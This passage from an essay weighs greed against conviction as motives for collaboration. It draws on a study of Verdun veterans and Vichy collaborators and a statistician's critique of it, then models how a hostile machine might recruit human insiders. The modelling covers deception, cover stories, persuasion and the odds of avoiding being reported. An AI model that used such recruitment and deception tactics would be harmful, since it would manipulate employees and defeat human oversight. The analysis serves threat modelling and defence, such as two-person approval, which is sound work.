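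Towns whose regiments had served at Verdun under Pétain produced 7 percent more collaborators per head. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Heroes and Villains*, found no such increase where regiments had served at Verdun after Pétain left, or under him elsewhere. They argue that shared heroism gave the veterans a standing that made Pétain's authoritarian views respectable at home. They conclude that money, the trauma of war and the tendency to follow a crowd could each have played a part alongside a change in values, but that none of them explains the result by itself. Support in these towns lasted into 1943 and 1944, when Germany was clearly losing, and some people even joined German units bound for the Eastern Front.

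If the result is right, conviction can change how many people collaborate, and can keep them at it after self-interest would tell them to stop. But 7 percent is a modest effect. Where an ordinary town produced 100 collaborators, a town of the same size with the Verdun connection produced 107, and the study doesn't say what moved the first 100. (It would be wrong to conclude that 93 percent of collaborators were selfish, since Pétain had admirers all over France and the comparison picks up only the extra influence of having served with him.)

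These convictions also included trust in Marshal Pétain, the French victor of Verdun. Many people who would never have welcomed the Germans for their own sake could follow him into working with them. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be to win over a human whom others already admired, and that person's own motives could be entirely selfish. On New Caprica the Cylons use President Baltar in roughly this way, though by then he isn't much admired.

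French historians have attacked the study, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) takes several of their objections seriously in a blog post also called *Heroes and Villains*. By 1916 the army had mixed men from different regions. The historians looked at infantrymen who were called up through the Châteauroux recruitment office in 1914 and died by the end of 1916. Only 10 percent were in the town's own regiment when they died. Many of the men who served at Verdun under Pétain therefore came from outside their regiment's home area.

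The researchers replied that the mixing should make the true effect larger than their estimate. Gelman accepts that this is true on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But the mixing also weakens the signal relative to the noise, so any effect that shows up is more likely to be exaggerated or to point in the wrong direction. Other differences between regions can then outweigh the signal more easily.

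The list of collaborators has problems too. It lists 9,403 people as members of the French Popular Party, a fascist party with an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members. It averages only 2.42 names per town. Differences between towns might therefore reflect who got onto the list rather than who collaborated.

The most important gap here concerns economic collaboration. The researchers say the list includes it, but the historians say it makes up a negligible part of the list. If the historians are right, the list leaves out most of the people who collaborated for profit and can't be used to compare greed with conviction. The study would still be a reasonable attempt to find out whether loyalty to a leader matters, though Gelman thinks its result is too fragile to take very seriously.

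### A thousand insiders

The evidence on the spies and the French collaborators does not include the number of people open to each motive or the fraction of them who act on it, and both are needed to settle the matter. An invented example shows how the answer depends on these two figures.

Suppose 1,000 insiders have access to something useful to a machine. Three hundred are open to temptation because they are in debt, lonely, bored or vain, and three believe the machine should win. If 1 percent of the tempted and half of the believers act, the expected totals are 3 selfish collaborators and 1.5 believers. If only 0.3 percent of the tempted act, the expected number of selfish collaborators falls to 0.9, and a collaborator is more likely to be a believer.

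| | Expected number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tempted, 1 percent act | 3 | 95 percent |
| 300 tempted, 0.3 percent act | 0.9 | 59 percent |
| 3 believers, half act | 1.5 | 88 percent |

The last column assumes that people decide independently. It matters more for a machine that needs only one insider, and in the first case it shows a much smaller lead for selfishness. Having twice as many selfish collaborators raises the chance of getting at least one only from 88 to 95 percent.

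There are 100 times as many tempted insiders as believers, but each believer is 50 times as likely to act if temptation succeeds 1 percent of the time, and about 167 times as likely if it succeeds 0.3 percent of the time. The tempted insiders produce more collaborators than the believers only if temptation succeeds more than 0.5 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real rate accurately enough to say which group produces more.

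The rate isn't fixed, either. It should be higher when the machine can deceive people about what they are doing or offer them a believable way out, and lower when they know they will share in the ruin. The 1 percent might apply to insiders who think they are helping a contractor, and the 0.3 percent to the same people after they learn the truth. An unusually persuasive machine could raise either figure, and might also create more believers.

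Security checks would change the numbers again. If the employer identifies and removes two of the three believers, the expected number of believers who act falls to 0.5, which is fewer than the number expected to give in to temptation, even at the lower rate. The employer can't do the same with the 300 people who might be tempted, because it would lose nearly a third of its staff, most of whom would never have done anything wrong. It would do better to make giving in harder, for instance by requiring two people to approve any outsider's access.

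In the example, the machine can also approach all 300 people without consequences. If it instead approaches them one at a time, 1 percent accept, and one in ten of those who refuse reports the offer, it has only about a one in eleven chance of finding a collaborator before someone reports it. If only one refusal in 100 leads to a report, its chances are about even. The risk of being reported favours the believer who comes forward unasked, but it also favours Six's method, because her cover story made a refusal nearly harmless.
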